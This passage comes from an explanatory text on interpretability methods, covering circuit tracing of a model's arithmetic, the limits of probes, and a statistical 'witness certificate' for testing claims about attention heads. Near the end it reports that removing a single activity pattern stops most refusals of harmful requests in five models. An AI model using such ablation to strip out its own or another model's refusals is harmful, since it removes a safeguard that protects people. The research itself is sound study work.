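When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but apparently the model didn't use it to get the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them "in its head".

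*Circuit Tracing* explains how the researchers obtain such traces. They train a *replacement model*, in which parts that are easier to interpret replace some of the network's own parts and approximate what they do. They then follow the steps of the replacement model's calculation on one prompt. This gives them a hypothesis about the original network that they can test with an intervention.

In one such test, the model had to supply the year for a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The correct year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the activity for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the activity for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's answer changed to 1998, as the last-digit path predicts.

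The test supports the claim that the model uses this path, but it is harder to show that the model never carries. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. The model could therefore still be carrying in a part of the network that the trace missed.

The trace also suggests a new behavioural test. If the rough estimate is too low by more than five, the final answer should be too low by exactly ten. Forgetting to carry produces the same error, but only in sums that involve a carry. The sum 32 + 41 has no carry, so an answer of 63 would favour the two-path explanation over a forgotten carry. A model that rarely gets such sums wrong would need to be tested on harder sums without a carry.

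Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three other models add with a helix. A position along a helix can give a number's rough size, and a position around a circle of ten gives its last digit, so the two accounts might describe similar calculations in different terms. It is also possible that the models calculate differently.

### What a probe reads and what a network uses

Li and colleagues' two-layer probe read black and white very accurately from a network that seems to record "mine" and "yours", but the probe could do the conversion itself. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network represents a quantity in the form the probe reports, or that the network uses the quantity at all. In the CHIVE experiments, reading a model's activity also didn't improve predictions of how an edit would change its behaviour.

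A probe can score well just because the input text gives away the answer. Garg re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chat model's internal activity. The probes' accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98, but a simple classifier that saw only the text of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played, with users written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model stores this information.

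An intervention is better evidence of use, but it can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Adding a pattern to the Sokoban agent's activity may do this, and so may combining parts of two ordinary runs. The altered network's response may not be a reliable guide to what the original does. Random controls and exact predictions reduce this problem but don't remove it.

### How many prompts are enough?

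Small samples can also make an intervention look more successful than it is. Suppose a researcher claims that swapping a set of heads works more than 90% of the time, but the true rate is 89.5%. In a test on 100 prompts, the measured rate will be above 90% about 39% of the time.

He and colleagues measured how often estimates support false claims in GPT-2 small and five similar models. When a claim was off by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still supported it 16% of the time. Claims further from the truth are easier to reject. In the ten versions of Pythia-160m, estimates from 100 prompts supported 12% of all the false claims tested.

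Searching for the best set of heads adds another problem, because a set can score highest partly by luck. In the Pythia models, the estimates from the search itself supported 151 of 855 false claims.

He and colleagues' stricter method, the *witness certificate*, keeps a running score for each set of heads. In a simplified version, the score starts at 1 and compares a success rate of 95% with the threshold of 90%. Each success multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

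$$0.9 \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.05}{0.10} = 1,$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. If the true rate is lower, the score tends to shrink. The chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher continues. With a single set of heads, 56 successes in a row would be enough, and each failure would cancel about 13 successes.

The full method combines several comparison rates because the true rate is unknown. It averages the scores of all the sets, and the researcher accepts the claim when that average reaches 20. A single set, the "witness", can bring the average to 20 if its own score is high enough. In 3,600 audits of claims that were false by small amounts, the certificate never supported a claim.

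He and colleagues then audited seven newer language models with 0.4 billion to 7.6 billion weights. Before each audit, they recorded the claim, the sets of heads to test and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. An uncertified claim may still be true.

The 220 successes and the 38% error rate aren't directly comparable. The error rate is for claims that the researchers knew to be false, whereas the 223 claims were chosen because they had looked true in a search and a pilot study. The audits show that researchers can check true claims strictly with a manageable amount of work, but not that 99% of claims about mechanisms are right.

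He and colleagues used the same method to certify that, in five of the models, removing a single pattern of activity stops most refusals of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Counting refusals without removing the pattern could not have shown that they depended on it.

He and colleagues found that recalling a country's capital takes exactly two heads in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, but exactly three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion. All three models got at least 99.9% of the capitals right. One successful set is enough to show that a given number of heads can do the task, but to show that fewer can't, they had to rule out every smaller set. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. The head counts apply to swaps at the last word of the prompts, and a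 different kind of prompt might need a different number of heads.
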